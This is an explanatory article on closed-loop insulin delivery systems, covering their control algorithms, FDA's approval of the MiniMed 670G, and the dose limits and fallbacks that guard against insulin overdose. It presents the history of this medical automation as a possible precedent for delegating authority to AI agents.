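# Closed-loop drug delivery as a precedent for delegated medical autonomy

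## What is closed-loop drug delivery, and what does the human still do?

Closed-loop drug delivery automatically adjusts a drug dose in response to measurements of the patient's body. A sensor reads a variable such as blood glucose or blood pressure, an algorithm (the controller) compares the reading with a target and calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The sensor then measures how the variable has changed, and the cycle repeats, usually without anyone approving each dose. The best-known examples are automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, which people with type 1 diabetes wear at home. Related systems deliver anesthetics, sedatives, fluids and blood-pressure drugs in hospitals. Regulators and patients handed over dosing in stages, which makes the history of these systems a possible precedent for deciding how much authority to give AI agents.

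The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "physiologic closed-loop controlled device" for more than drug pumps. The examples in FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) include ventilators that adjust the oxygen supply as blood oxygen changes, and machines that warm or cool a patient to hold a set temperature.

A conventional insulin pump delivers a programmed background rate, plus larger doses when the wearer requests them (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). It is not a closed loop, because it doesn't adjust doses in response to the wearer's glucose. If glucose drops dangerously at three in the morning, the pump keeps delivering insulin at the programmed rate. Any feedback has to come through the wearer. *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification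 of Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, 2019) calls the patient a "manual controller", who may check glucose nine or ten times a day, estimates the carbohydrates in every meal, and has to remember to turn the pump off for exercise.

### Why insulin is hard to dose

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells of the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lets many of the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. Treatment replaces it with a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high glucose readings. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone whose basal rate is 1 unit an hour and who needs 15 units at once for a large meal.

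The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and the share of time a person spends in that range is called time in range. Glucose below 70 is hypoglycemia, which becomes clinically serious below 54. Doctors also use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Bequette and colleagues cite an American Diabetes Association goal of under 7%. An average can look good even when a person swings between highs and lows, so trials of these devices generally also report time in range and time below range.

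Too much insulin starves the brain of glucose and can lead to seizures, coma or death within hours, whereas too little usually damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart over years. But a pump that stops is safe only for a while, because a body with almost no insulin burns fat instead of glucose and releases acidic ketones into the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis that can also be fatal.

Insulin also acts with a delay. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work 10 to 15 minutes after the pump delivers it under the skin, according to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, and peaks after one to two hours. *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes* reports an average time to peak of 79 minutes in adults during 12 weeks of closed-loop use. Kushner and colleagues say the insulin is gone after three to five hours.

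The sensor adds its own lag. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) sits under the skin and reports glucose every few minutes, but it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which trails glucose in the blood. Bequette and colleagues estimate that lag at 5 to 10 minutes, with another 5 to 10 for filtering and other processing. Because insulin's effect then takes around 75 minutes to peak, a controller that first detects a meal from rising glucose gets the full effect of its response about an hour and a half late. To compensate, most current systems have the user announce the meal and dose for it in advance.

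No one can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. Kushner and colleagues compare the problem to cruise control in a car with a sticking accelerator and no brakes. Insulin lowers glucose, and an insulin-only pump has no way to raise it. The pump can withhold further insulin while the liver releases glucose, but sugar by mouth works faster, and the person has to supply it. Bequette and colleagues note that human intervention in closed-loop trials consists almost entirely of extra carbohydrate to make up for excess insulin.

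Any sensible dose calculation must therefore account for insulin on board, meaning insulin from earlier doses that has not finished acting. The standard meal-dose formula, as Naik, Manzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System*, set it out, is:

bolus = (carbohydrates ÷ carbohydrate ratio) + (current glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

Suppose a person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers their glucose by 30 mg/dL. They are about to eat 60 grams, their reading is 180 against a target of 120, and they have 2 units still active. The formula gives 6 + 2 − 2, or 6 units. Without the last term they would take 8, and the effect of the extra 2 units would come an hour or more later. Every input except the sensor reading is an estimate, and the carbohydrate count is often a guess.

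### How the controller calculates a dose

Engineers have approached the calculation in three main ways. The simplest to write down is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard method from industry. Let the error be current glucose minus target. Then:

insulin rate = K₁ × error + K₂ × (running sum of past errors) + K₃ × (rate of change of glucose)

The three K values are weights that the designer tunes. The first term responds to how high glucose is now, the second corrects a deviation that persists, and the third, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) describes it, is a basic estimate of the future. Because glucose stays high for a long time after a meal, the second term's running sum grows and can keep insulin flowing after it is no longer needed. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* identifies this "windup"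 as a possible cause of hypoglycemia. Despite this problem, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* records as the first commercial system of its kind, used PID.

Model predictive control (MPC) starts from a mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin and food. At each step the controller searches for the sequence of future doses that makes the following sum as small as possible:

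Σ Q × (predicted glucose − target)² + Σ R × (change in dose from one step to the next)²

The first part penalizes predicted glucose for straying from the target, and the second penalizes abrupt changes in dosing; Q and R set how much each counts. The controller considers only doses within set limits. It delivers the first dose in the plan, takes a new reading, and solves the problem again. Naik and colleagues use this form in a research system at the University of Bern, which they had tested only on simulated patients. Prediction partly offsets the delays described above, but it depends on an accurate model, and a person's response to insulin shifts with illness, exercise and time of day.

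Rule-based control replaces the optimization with explicit instructions. A well-documented case is OpenAPS, an open-source design that people with diabetes developed for their own use. Its original algorithm reads the sensor every five minutes and projects where glucose will end up:

eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board)

Insulin sensitivity here is the same number as the correction factor above. If the person in the earlier example has a reading of 180 and 2 units active, the projection is 180 − 60 = 120, which is on target, so no extra insulin is needed. With only 1 unit active, the projection is 150. The controller calculates the temporary basal rate that would supply the missing unit over the next 30 minutes, which is an extra 2 units an hour, subject to a maximum. Other rules cover conflicting signals. For example, if glucose is already falling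 while the projection is still above target, the controller cancels any temporary rate and returns to the programmed one. A related approach, fuzzy logic, uses graded categories instead of hard thresholds to approximate what a diabetes clinician would do. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* lists it with PID and MPC among the methods used in commercial systems.

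Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomized crossover trial in which participants spent 74.4% of the time in range with a personalized MPC controller and 63.7% with PID, with no significant difference in time below 70. This result favors MPC, but the trial compared only two particular controllers. Their review also cites an analysis of 28 randomized trials in which Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, a descendant of the PID-based 670G, had the highest time in range among commercial hybrid systems. Tuning, sensors and the demands on the user evidently matter as much as the type of algorithm.

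### The ladder from watching to "set-and-forget"

Systems differ a lot in how much of this work they take over from the person. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the progression by the jobs that remain for the user. The table summarizes their account.

| Stage | What the device does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-augmented pump | Shows glucose continuously | Makes every insulin decision, for lows, highs, meals and exercise; handles equipment failure |
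| Low-glucose suspend, including predictive versions | Withholds insulin for an actual or predicted low | Manages highs, meals, exercise and equipment failure |
| Hybrid closed loop | Also increases insulin for highs | Announces meals, exercise and changes in insulin sensitivity; handles equipment failure |
| AID without meal announcement | Also gives enough insulin for meals it has not been told about | Manages exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity and equipment failure |
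| AID without any announcement | Also copes with exercise, stress and illness | Handles equipment failure |
| Fully closed loop | Runs for days on a "set-and-forget" basis | Deals with an occasional equipment failure |

Commercial systems are on the hybrid rung. In January 2026 Lal and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers were testing products without meal announcements, but none had regulatory clearance for that use. People running the OpenAPS algorithm on systems they had set up themselves were already going without meal announcements. They could also move between rungs by announcing one meal and leaving the next to the algorithm, so a rung describes how someone uses a system as much as the system itself.

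At every level of automation in the table, the person still has to deal with equipment failure. The thin tube that carries insulin under the skin can fail before its scheduled replacement at three days, and according to Bequette and colleagues, many such faults do not set off the pump's pressure alarm. Lying on the sensor during sleep can cause a falsely low reading. Each higher level of automation removes routine work and leaves the person with rarer, less familiar problems. Lal and colleagues report that once users no longer have to announce meals, they often find it hard to remember to announce the less frequent events that still require it, such as exercise.

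Writers disagree about what counts as "fully closed loop", the top rung of the ladder. Some apply the term to any system that works without meal announcements or manual boluses. Others reserve it for a system that needs no user input at all, and a third group for one with no human involvement in operation or oversight. By the strictest definition, a system that doses for every meal but needs a warning before a run is still a hybrid. The disagreement affects even simple factual claims. *Advancements in Insulin Pumps* names the STG-55, made by the Japanese company Nikkiso, as the only commercially available fully closed-loop system, but the STG-55 is a hospital bedside machine, and the ladder covers wearable systems that dose under the skin. Lal and colleagues use "AID without meal announcement" instead of "fully closed loop" for systems that only drop the meal announcement, which describes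 the change more precisely.

### Permission, watching and responsibility

The ladder describes what a device does and which tasks it leaves to people. Who watches the device and who answers for harm can vary independently of that. For example, a hybrid system is allowed to raise or lower a sleeping child's basal insulin all night, whether a parent is following the readings on a phone in the next room or everyone is asleep. An anesthetic machine could have the same permission to adjust a drug, but with a trained specialist beside it throughout. If a fault in the child's system causes severely low blood sugar, the manufacturer, the prescribing doctor and the parents could each bear some responsibility, and the controller's permissions do not determine how that responsibility is divided.

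FDA defines several terms for the limits of what a device may do. Entrance criteria are the information about the patient, the clinical situation, the device or the surroundings that the device needs to begin an automated mode. This information can come from a user, the device itself or another device. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user when an automated mode is ending, such as the patient's state and how much drug the device has delivered. This definition is closer to a handover note than to the usual engineering meaning, which is a threshold for stopping. Fallback mode is the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. For example, when OpenAPS lacks data or receives conflicting data, it returns to the wearer's programmed basal rate, as an ordinary pump would. If the device doesn't detect a fault, it won't enter fallback mode,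 so a person has to notice the problem.

Four further definitions concern that person, whose role, as FDA puts it, can change from active to passive:

- Automation bias is the tendency to give greater belief to information from automation without verifying it. A wearer who treats a falsely low sensor reading as real, without a fingerstick check, would be an example.
- Complacency is monitoring the technology less regularly or less vigilantly, out of a lower suspicion of error and a stronger belief in its accuracy.
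- Loss of situational awareness is a reduced awareness of the state of the patient or the technology, because the device now makes and carries out the clinical decisions. When an alarm sounds, the user may have no idea how much insulin is on board.
- Skill degradation is a decline in the ability to make and carry out decisions, which can follow when automation consistently does both. Someone who has not calculated a meal dose for two years may struggle to do it on the day the pump fails.

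The first two both involve trust but call for different remedies. A louder alarm might help a complacent user, who may not look at the screen, but it might do nothing for a user with automation bias, who looks at the screen and believes what it shows. The FDA asks manufacturers to plan for all four but acknowledges that such errors can't always be predicted until people use the device in realistic conditions.

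The terms are less helpful for assigning responsibility. FDA addresses its guidance to manufacturers, so a commercial system has at least an identifiable company with duties toward the regulator. Under the OpenAPS documentation, by contrast, anyone who uses the tools agrees to release the contributors from liability. The person who assembles the system becomes its operator and monitor, and gives up any claim against the people who wrote the dosing code.

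## How did the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system win approval?

The first hybrid closed loop to reach the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which FDA approved on September 28, 2016 for people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over. About eleven years earlier, the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation (JDRF), a US charity that had mostly funded the search for a cure, decided to pay for research on automated dosing. Douglas Lowenstein's 2024 history for Breakthrough T1D, as JDRF is now called, gives the campaigners' version of events. Its early chapters portray FDA unfavorably, but the official who ran the agency's device center conceded to Lowenstein that his staff had not been "engaging in a constructive manner".

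At a National Institutes of Health meeting in December 2005, Al Mann, the founder of the pump maker MiniMed, said that closed-loop insulin systems would kill people. When JDRF asked FDA what evidence it would need, officials told the charity to think about mice before humans. FDA also distrusted the glucose sensors of the time and allowed patients to use them only to supplement fingerstick tests. If a sensor reads 250 when the true value is 90, a controller will give insulin to someone who needs none.

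### Stopping insulin before adding it

Aaron Kowalski, a JDRF scientist who has type 1 diabetes, published a six-step roadmap in 2009. *New technologies for diabetes* describes a first step in which the pump shuts off for a fixed time when the user doesn't answer a low-glucose alarm. At step two, the controller cuts insulin for a predicted low. It may first give more insulin at step three, but only for a predicted high, such as a reading above 200 mg/dL. Step four is the hybrid closed loop, step five removes the meal announcement, and step six adds other hormones.

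Kowalski put stopping insulin delivery first partly because it was easier to build and partly because it addressed the worry about sensors. If the sensor on a suspend-only pump reads falsely high, the pump keeps delivering insulin at its programmed rate, and the wearer is no worse off than with an ordinary pump. If the sensor reads falsely low, the wearer misses some insulin. FDA later judged that a two-hour suspension was unlikely to cause clinically significant ketoacidosis, even if the pump stopped by mistake while glucose was normal or high. A pump that can add insulin has no comparable limit on the harm from a sensor error unless its designers build one in.

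Medtronic began selling a step-one pump, the Veo, outside the United States in 2009. FDA approved the equivalent, the MiniMed 530G, in September 2013 for ages 16 and over. A clinician set a threshold between 60 and 90 mg/dL, according to Medtronic (2013). When the sensor reading reached it, the pump sounded an alarm, and if the wearer didn't respond, it stopped all insulin for two hours. The wearer could restart delivery at any time. With its alerts on, the sensor detected up to 93% of low-glucose episodes, but a third of the alerts were false.

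The evidence for suspension came from randomized trials. In the largest, ASPIRE, 121 of 247 participants had the suspend feature, and over three months their pumps automatically suspended insulin 1,438 times, about 12 times each, after night-time alarms went unanswered. AJMC's *Amid Uproar Over Term Artificial Pancreas, How Will Patients, Payers Respond?* (2013) reports that these participants had 31.8% fewer night-time lows than the control group. All four severe episodes occurred in the control group, and nobody developed ketoacidosis. The Medical Letter also describes a six-month trial of 95 adults and children, in which moderate and severe lows came to 9.5 per 100 patient-months with suspension and 34.2 without. That difference probably overstates the benefit of suspension, because the comparison group wore standard pumps without sensors, and having a sensor may itself have reduced lows.

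Step two reached Europe in January 2015 with Medtronic's 640G. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, the pump suspended basal insulin when glucose was within 70 mg/dL of the wearer's low limit and was predicted to come within 20 mg/dL of it in half an hour. For someone with a limit of 60, that means a reading of 130 or less that is predicted to fall to 80 or lower.

The MiniMed 630G, which FDA approved on August 10, 2016, could suspend insulin only at a threshold, as the device category in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2016) shows. Seven weeks later, the 670G introduced both predictive suspension and automatic increases in insulin to Medtronic's American customers. FDA had allowed pumps to withhold insulin automatically about three years before it allowed them to add it, but it had no separate period of experience with predictive suspension on Medtronic pumps before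 it allowed automatic increases.

### The quarrel over "artificial pancreas"

When Medtronic announced the 530G in 2013, it called the pump an "artificial pancreas device system". The phrase came from FDA, which had already created a product category called "Artificial Pancreas Device System, Threshold Suspend". This category was the lowest of three levels. The two higher levels were for systems that keep glucose within a range and systems that hold it near a target.

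Many journalists missed the qualification. A blog post on *Discover* magazine's site told readers that the device injected the right doses to keep glucose stable, which it could not do. Mike Hoskins, who wrote for the patient site DiabetesMine, thought Medtronic had not meant to mislead but called its use of the phrase "irresponsible and lazy". Scott Hanselman, a software blogger with type 1 diabetes, told AJMC that the pump "wouldn't eliminate the need for me to do a single thing" he already did. Both accepted that the suspend feature had some value, and neither advised readers against buying the pump. Medtronic replied that it had never wanted people to think the system was fully automated. JDRF (2013) welcomed the approval but reserved the phrase for a fully automated closed loop.

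The critics had the stronger argument. A pump that stops insulin for two hours when its wearer is asleep can prevent a seizure, but the wearer still has to count every carbohydrate and decide every dose. FDA gave the 670G the plainer generic name "automated insulin delivery system", although its product code kept the old phrase. In the press release announcing the approval, FDA still described the device as adjusting insulin "with little or no input from the user", but also explained that users must request their own mealtime doses.

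### Virtual patients, then hotels, then homes

Animal studies would have delayed human trials by years, so Boris Kovatchev at the University of Virginia and Claudio Cobelli at the University of Padua offered the FDA a computer simulator instead. It contained 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each virtual person was a set of values for equations describing how glucose passes from the gut into the blood and how insulin acts on it. The designers varied body weight, insulin needs and other characteristics to match the spread among real patients, and they also modeled the errors of sensors and pumps. A researcher could connect any control algorithm to this population and simulate a full day in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

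In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal testing of these algorithms. Kovatchev's team began a hospital trial three months later, and a JDRF scientist estimated that the FDA's decision saved at least five years. Simulation lets engineers test failures that no ethics committee would let them create in a human trial. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and unannounced meals as examples. Simulation can rule out a bad algorithm, but good results in virtual patients don't guarantee good results in real ones.

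Medtronic tested an early version of its 670G algorithm on dogs before trying it on people, rather than taking this shortcut. It also used its own simulator. The Virginia and Padua simulator therefore contributed at most indirectly to this approval, by letting university groups show sooner that closed loops could work in humans.

Those first human trials took place at the bedside. Tom Brobson, a participant in the 2008 Virginia study, wore two sensors in case one failed, and staff wheeled the equipment along on a metal cart whenever he went to the bathroom. JDRF then pressed FDA to let participants leave the hospital. In June 2011, FDA issued draft guidance limited to suspend-only pumps, which were already on sale in more than 40 countries. JDRF responded with a petition of over 120,000 signatures and full-page newspaper advertisements. FDA moved the work to a different team and in November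 2012 published guidance for companies on the trials a closed loop would need.

Researchers loosened supervision in stages, running trials first overnight in hotels and at camps, then for several days at home, and finally for months of ordinary life. During a trial at a Virginia resort, doctors watched the children's readings on a computer and asked parents not to respond to alerts as they usually would, so that the system could work. Progress was uneven across the field. *Artificial Pancreas Device Systems for the Closed-Loop Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Trevitt, Simpson and Wood, 2015) counted 18 closed-loop systems in clinical trials, with seven still in inpatient settings, five in outpatient settings and six in homes.

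### What the 670G did every five minutes

According to FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, the sensor sent a glucose value to the pump every five minutes. In Auto Mode, the controller then raised, lowered or stopped basal insulin, aiming for 120 mg/dL, or 150 if the wearer had set a temporary target for exercise. It could raise basal insulin only up to a limit, and it never gave a bolus by itself. When a fingerstick reading was above 150, the pump calculated whether a correction bolus was needed and, if so, recommended one, and the user decided whether to take it.

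Before Auto Mode could start, the pump had to run in Manual Mode for 48 hours, and the user had to enter a carbohydrate ratio, cancel any temporary basal rate and supply a fingerstick reading taken in the previous 12 minutes.

The controller stopped adjusting the basal rate if it had been giving too much or too little insulin, if the sensor seemed faulty or disagreed with the fingerstick meter, or if no sensor reading had arrived for more than five minutes. The pump then switched to a steady rate called Safe Basal and prompted the user to fix the problem. If the problem wasn't fixed within 90 minutes, the pump went back to Manual Mode, where it automatically suspended insulin for low glucose only if the user had turned that feature on. A wearer who slept through the prompts could therefore end the night on what was effectively an ordinary pump.

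Users still had considerable work to do. They counted carbohydrates and gave themselves a bolus for each meal. They calibrated the sensor with a fingerstick at least every 12 hours, and the FDA recommended four calibrations a day. They replaced the sensor weekly and the infusion set every two or three days.

They were also supposed to check with a fingerstick before any manual dose, because FDA did not consider the sensor accurate enough for a person to dose from. Yet the controller dosed from the same sensor up to 288 times a day. Sensor errors matter less there, because the controller makes small changes to a background rate and can reverse them at the next reading, whereas a mealtime bolus is large and cannot be taken back. An error that persists for hours is more dangerous, so the pump compared the sensor with the meter and switched to the steady Safe Basal rate when the two disagreed.

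### What the pivotal study could show

Medtronic ran the main study between June 2015 and March 2016. Of 126 people who began the two-week run-in, 124 entered the study phase and 123 finished. During the run-in, they wore the 670G with all its automatic features turned off. They then used it for three months, starting with six days in Manual Mode. Each participant needed a companion in the same building at night, close enough to hear the alarms. Participants also uploaded pump data daily for the first two weeks of Auto Mode.

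All but one participant also spent several days in a hotel, a stay meant to put the system under strain. They exercised for at least four hours a day and ate what they liked, while staff drew blood to check the sensor, including every half hour through one night.

| Sensor measurement | Two-week run-in, automation off | Three-month study phase |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 150.2 mg/dL | 150.8 mg/dL |
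| Time at or below 50 mg/dL | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Time at or below 70 mg/dL | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Time in range, up to 180 mg/dL | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 27.4% | 24.5% |

Time with glucose at or below 70 mg/dL fell by 44%, from about 85 minutes a day to 48. Average HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. No participants had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. Runge and Brown report in *The FDA Approves Medtronic's MiniMed 670G Hybrid Closed Loop System* that 80% of participants chose to keep the device afterwards, although many users outside the trial later stopped using its automatic mode.

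The study had no control group, and FDA noted that Medtronic had not designed it to compare the 670G with other treatments. It compared each participant with their own baseline, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the result. This problem affects the HbA1c figure most, because the starting value reflects the months before enrollment, when participants had neither the study's training nor calls from its staff to check on them. By the usual conversion (average glucose = 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7), the run-in average of 150 mg/dL already corresponds to an HbA1c of about 6.9%. Two weeks of sensor data is too little for a firm estimate, but it suggests that much of the improvement may have come from joining the trial and not from Auto Mode.

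The fall in lows is better evidence, since participants had the same pump, sensor and training in both periods, and average glucose did not rise. But the run-in also excluded automatic suspension, so a suspend-only pump might have produced much of the same benefit. The study could not show how much the new permission to add insulin contributed. The most likely sign of its effect is the fall in time above 180, by about 40 minutes a day, or 11% of its starting level.

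The study recorded no severe lows, but it was too small to rule out a rate as high as one for every ten years of use. When no events occur, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the amount of observation, which here was about 31 person-years (123 people for a quarter of a year). Medtronic had also excluded anyone with two or more severe lows in the previous six months, the people most likely to have another.

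A single-arm study is much better at exposing faults, and this one exposed several. FDA's summary lists 24 episodes of severe high glucose, seven in the run-in and 17 in the study phase. Infusion-set problems caused 11. Five followed from a software or hardware problem that drained the pump's backup battery. Medtronic fixed that problem in the version FDA approved. In one case, the sensor triggered Safe Basal and its steady insulin rate was too low for the wearer. FDA accepted that no change was needed because the fallback had worked as designed.

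### A fast approval with conditions

The 670G went through premarket approval, FDA's route for the highest-risk devices (class III). FDA had not yet created the moderate-risk category that later controllers used. FDA received the application on June 16, 2016 and approved it 104 days later, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. Runge and Brown put that at about a third of the usual time. FDA prioritized the application because the technology was new, and did not convene an outside advisory panel.

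The 104 days cover only the time after Medtronic applied. FDA staff had approached the company in 2013 and met with it monthly to speed up the project. By their account, Medtronic had not planned to be on the market until 2019. Reviewers therefore knew the device well by the time the application arrived. The drawback is that officials who had spent three years urging a company to hurry then had to judge what it submitted.

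FDA made collecting some of the missing evidence a condition of sale. The approval order (FDA, 2016) required Medtronic to run a one-year controlled safety study, submit a protocol within 30 days, and report progress every six months for the first two years. The company also had to state each year how many devices it had sold, so that FDA could calculate rates of reported harm. It had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them, and submit any change affecting safety or effectiveness to FDA before making it. FDA could withdraw the approval if Medtronic did not comply with these requirements.

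The order also required a prominent warning against use by children under seven or by anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day, because the system could not operate safely below that amount. Medtronic was already studying 105 children aged 7 to 13, using the same before-and-after design. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports that their time in range rose from 56.2% to 65.0%, with no severe lows. FDA extended the approval to this age group in June 2018.

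In August 2020, FDA extended approval to children aged two to six with the MiniMed 770G, which ran the same control algorithm on newer pump hardware. FDA had given that application special status because no approved alternative existed for the age group, according to the summary in Innolitics' *MiniMed 770G System*. FDA approved each of these extensions as a supplement to the 2016 application. It did the same in December 2025 for a change to the 780G, the 670G's more automated successor.

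## What keeps a dosing algorithm from giving too much insulin?

The MiniMed 670G could adjust only the background (basal) rate of insulin. Some later systems can also give correction boluses without the user's approval, including Control-IQ, which runs on Tandem Diabetes Care's pumps, and SmartGuard, Medtronic's current controller. Insulet's Omnipod 5 gives no automatic boluses but can raise its basal rate to four times the usual level. Insulin can't be removed once it is delivered, so designers limit how much each controller may deliver, how fast and for how long, mostly with simple arithmetic.

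### One wrong reading

Suppose a person's true glucose is 140 mg/dL but the sensor reads 220. Their target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. A full correction would be:

(220 − 120) ÷ 50 = 2.0 units

Two units of insulin lower glucose by 100, which takes this person from 140 to 40, low enough to cause a seizure. In general, a full correction leaves someone below target by the amount the sensor overestimates, which is 80 here.

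Control-IQ calculates the full correction but delivers only 60% of it, according to NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026). It does this at most once an hour, according to a Tandem Diabetes Care user guide for the version before the current Control-IQ+. In the example, the person gets 1.2 units and their glucose ends at 80. It would take a sensor error of about 97 to bring them down to 70 under the 60% rule, compared with 50 under a full correction.

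The example assumes that glucose is otherwise steady, that no earlier insulin is still working and that the correction factor is exactly right. The real system, Control-IQ, uses the glucose it predicts for 30 minutes ahead, and its automatic boluses aim for 110. With that target, the dose would be 1.32 units and the person would end at 74. Control-IQ also gives an automatic bolus only when it is already increasing basal insulin, and that extra insulin would lower the person's glucose further.

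If the sensor error persists, the 60% rule on its own only delays low glucose. Suppose half the insulin has acted after an hour, so that true glucose is 110 and the sensor reads 190. Another 60% correction toward 120 would add 0.84 units, and the person would end at 38, slightly worse than after the single full correction. Control-IQ has two further protections. It gives an automatic bolus only if it predicts glucose of at least 180, so a reading of 190 that is already falling may not trigger one. It also accounts for insulin that is still active when it calculates the dose, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' advice to patients.

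### Counting the insulin already given

No sensor measures insulin on board. The controller estimates it by multiplying each past dose by the fraction that should still be active, then adding up the results:

insulin on board = Σ (dose × fraction still active)

As in the standard meal-dose formula, the controller subtracts this total from the correction. In the second hour of the example, 0.6 units are still active, so the full correction is 1.4 − 0.6, or 0.8 units, and 60% of that is 0.48 units. The person would end at 56 instead of 38, which is still too low but much less dangerous.

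The estimate depends heavily on how long the controller is set to assume insulin lasts. If activity declines in a straight line over four hours, 3 units given two hours ago count as 1.5. If the assumed duration is two hours, they count as zero, and the formula allows 1.5 units more, enough to lower this person's glucose by another 75. SmartGuard users can choose any duration from 2 to 8 hours, according to the FDA clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces. A comparison chart by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, lists two hours as the setting for the most aggressive delivery. Insulin under the skin generally acts for three to five hours, so people who choose two hours are in effect asking for larger doses.

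Systems also differ in what they count as insulin on board. Omnipod 5 includes meal boluses, corrections and automatically delivered insulin, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*. Some research controllers count automatic insulin only as the difference from the programmed basal rate, because basal insulin is meant to hold glucose steady and leaves none to correct high glucose.

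Subtracting insulin on board prevents "stacking", in which a controller doses repeatedly for the same high before the first dose has worked. It does not limit the first dose after a false reading, because there may be no earlier insulin to subtract.

### Targets and caps

The lowest target a system permits is also a safety limit, since a controller aiming for 100 has less room for error than one aiming for 120. Control-IQ users can't choose a target. Its standard target range for glucose is 112.5–160, which narrows to 112.5–120 during sleep and rises to 140–160 for exercise. SmartGuard users can choose 100, 110 or 120, but its automatic correction boluses aim for 120 whatever the setting. Medtronic therefore lets the controller use only basal insulin to reach the lower targets, which it can reduce again five minutes later.

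Omnipod 5 had a minimum target of 110 until December 2025, when FDA cleared a target of 100. The evidence was a simulation, which Insulet compared with real-world results at 110, according to the summary in Innolitics (2025). Omnipod reports on its website that, in a simulated comparison, the lower target added 2.5 percentage points of time in range, and time below 70 differed by 0.4 points, or about six minutes a day. The test allowed a difference of up to 2 points. That margin was generous, because adults and adolescents in Omnipod 5's main trial spent 1.3% of their time below 70, and an increase of 2 points would have more than doubled it.

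One of several kinds of cap on delivery is Control-IQ's 6-unit limit on each automatic bolus, which users can't raise. How much it protects someone depends on how much insulin they use. NHS Forth Valley's guide recommends a correction factor below about 1,580 divided by daily insulin. For someone who takes 100 units a day, that is roughly 16 mg/dL per unit, and the cap takes effect when predicted glucose reaches about 270 mg/dL. For someone who takes 50 units a day, predicted glucose would have to exceed 420 mg/dL, which is higher than common sensors can report, so the cap will probably never limit their dose.

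Control-IQ also suspends delivery for at least five minutes if the pump has delivered half of the person's usual daily insulin within two hours, counting manual boluses, and this remains true for 20 minutes. For someone on 50 units a day, half is 25 units, which can be fatal if they have not eaten and get no treatment. The limit could interrupt a controller that keeps giving too much insulin or a series of mistaken boluses, but too late to prevent serious harm.

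Omnipod 5 instead limits the rate of delivery. It counts about half of a person's daily insulin as basal and spreads that half over 24 hours. For someone on 50 units a day, this gives a baseline of about 1 unit an hour and a ceiling of about 4.2. Delivering 2 units above baseline at that ceiling takes almost 40 minutes. About eight new sensor readings arrive in that time, and the system can use them to change the dose, which it can't do with a bolus. A single false reading can cause at most one oversized five-minute dose, about a quarter of a unit above baseline.

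The Omnipod ceiling changes over time, however, because the system recalculates the baseline each time the person replaces the Pod, the disposable pump. The calculation uses the insulin the person received, including automatic insulin, so higher use in one period permits higher delivery in the next. Insulet sets a tighter limit for the first Pod because the system has no history yet.

oref0, the open-source algorithm behind OpenAPS, limits insulin delivery with both fixed and relative caps. By default, its temporary basal rate can't exceed the lowest of three values: the pump's own maximum setting, three times the highest rate in the wearer's daily schedule, and four times the currently scheduled rate. A separate setting limits how much insulin on board the algorithm may build up. Newer versions can also give small automatic boluses.

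### Stopping insulin, and stopping for too long

If Control-IQ predicts that glucose will be at or below 70 in 30 minutes, it can cut basal delivery to zero. During exercise the threshold is 80. A bolus that is already running continues, and the user can start another. Medtronic's predictive suspension feature, which works only in manual mode, is stricter. It cancels any running bolus and stops all insulin for between 30 minutes and two hours, although the user can restart delivery at any time.

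Suspending insulin delivery can make up for a moderate overdose. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* reports a trial of an early Omnipod controller in which 12 adults took a correct bolus for one meal and a bolus 30% too large for an identical meal. Median time with glucose below 70 over the next four hours was zero in both cases. The trial was small, staff supervised the participants in a hotel, and, more importantly, the sensor was working. In the earlier example, the sensor reads 80 too high, so when true glucose falls to 70 it shows 150, and the controller gets no signal to stop.

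Designers also limit how long a controller may stay at maximum or zero delivery. Hours at maximum could mean that the sensor reads falsely high or that insulin is leaking instead of entering the body. Hours at zero could mean that the sensor reads falsely low, and the person risks ketoacidosis. After prolonged maximum delivery, Omnipod 5 prompts the user to check the sensor and look for the cause of the high glucose. After prolonged suspension, it delivers a restricted basal rate until the user clears the alarm. SmartGuard likewise switches to a fixed rate when it reaches its time limit for maximum or minimum delivery.

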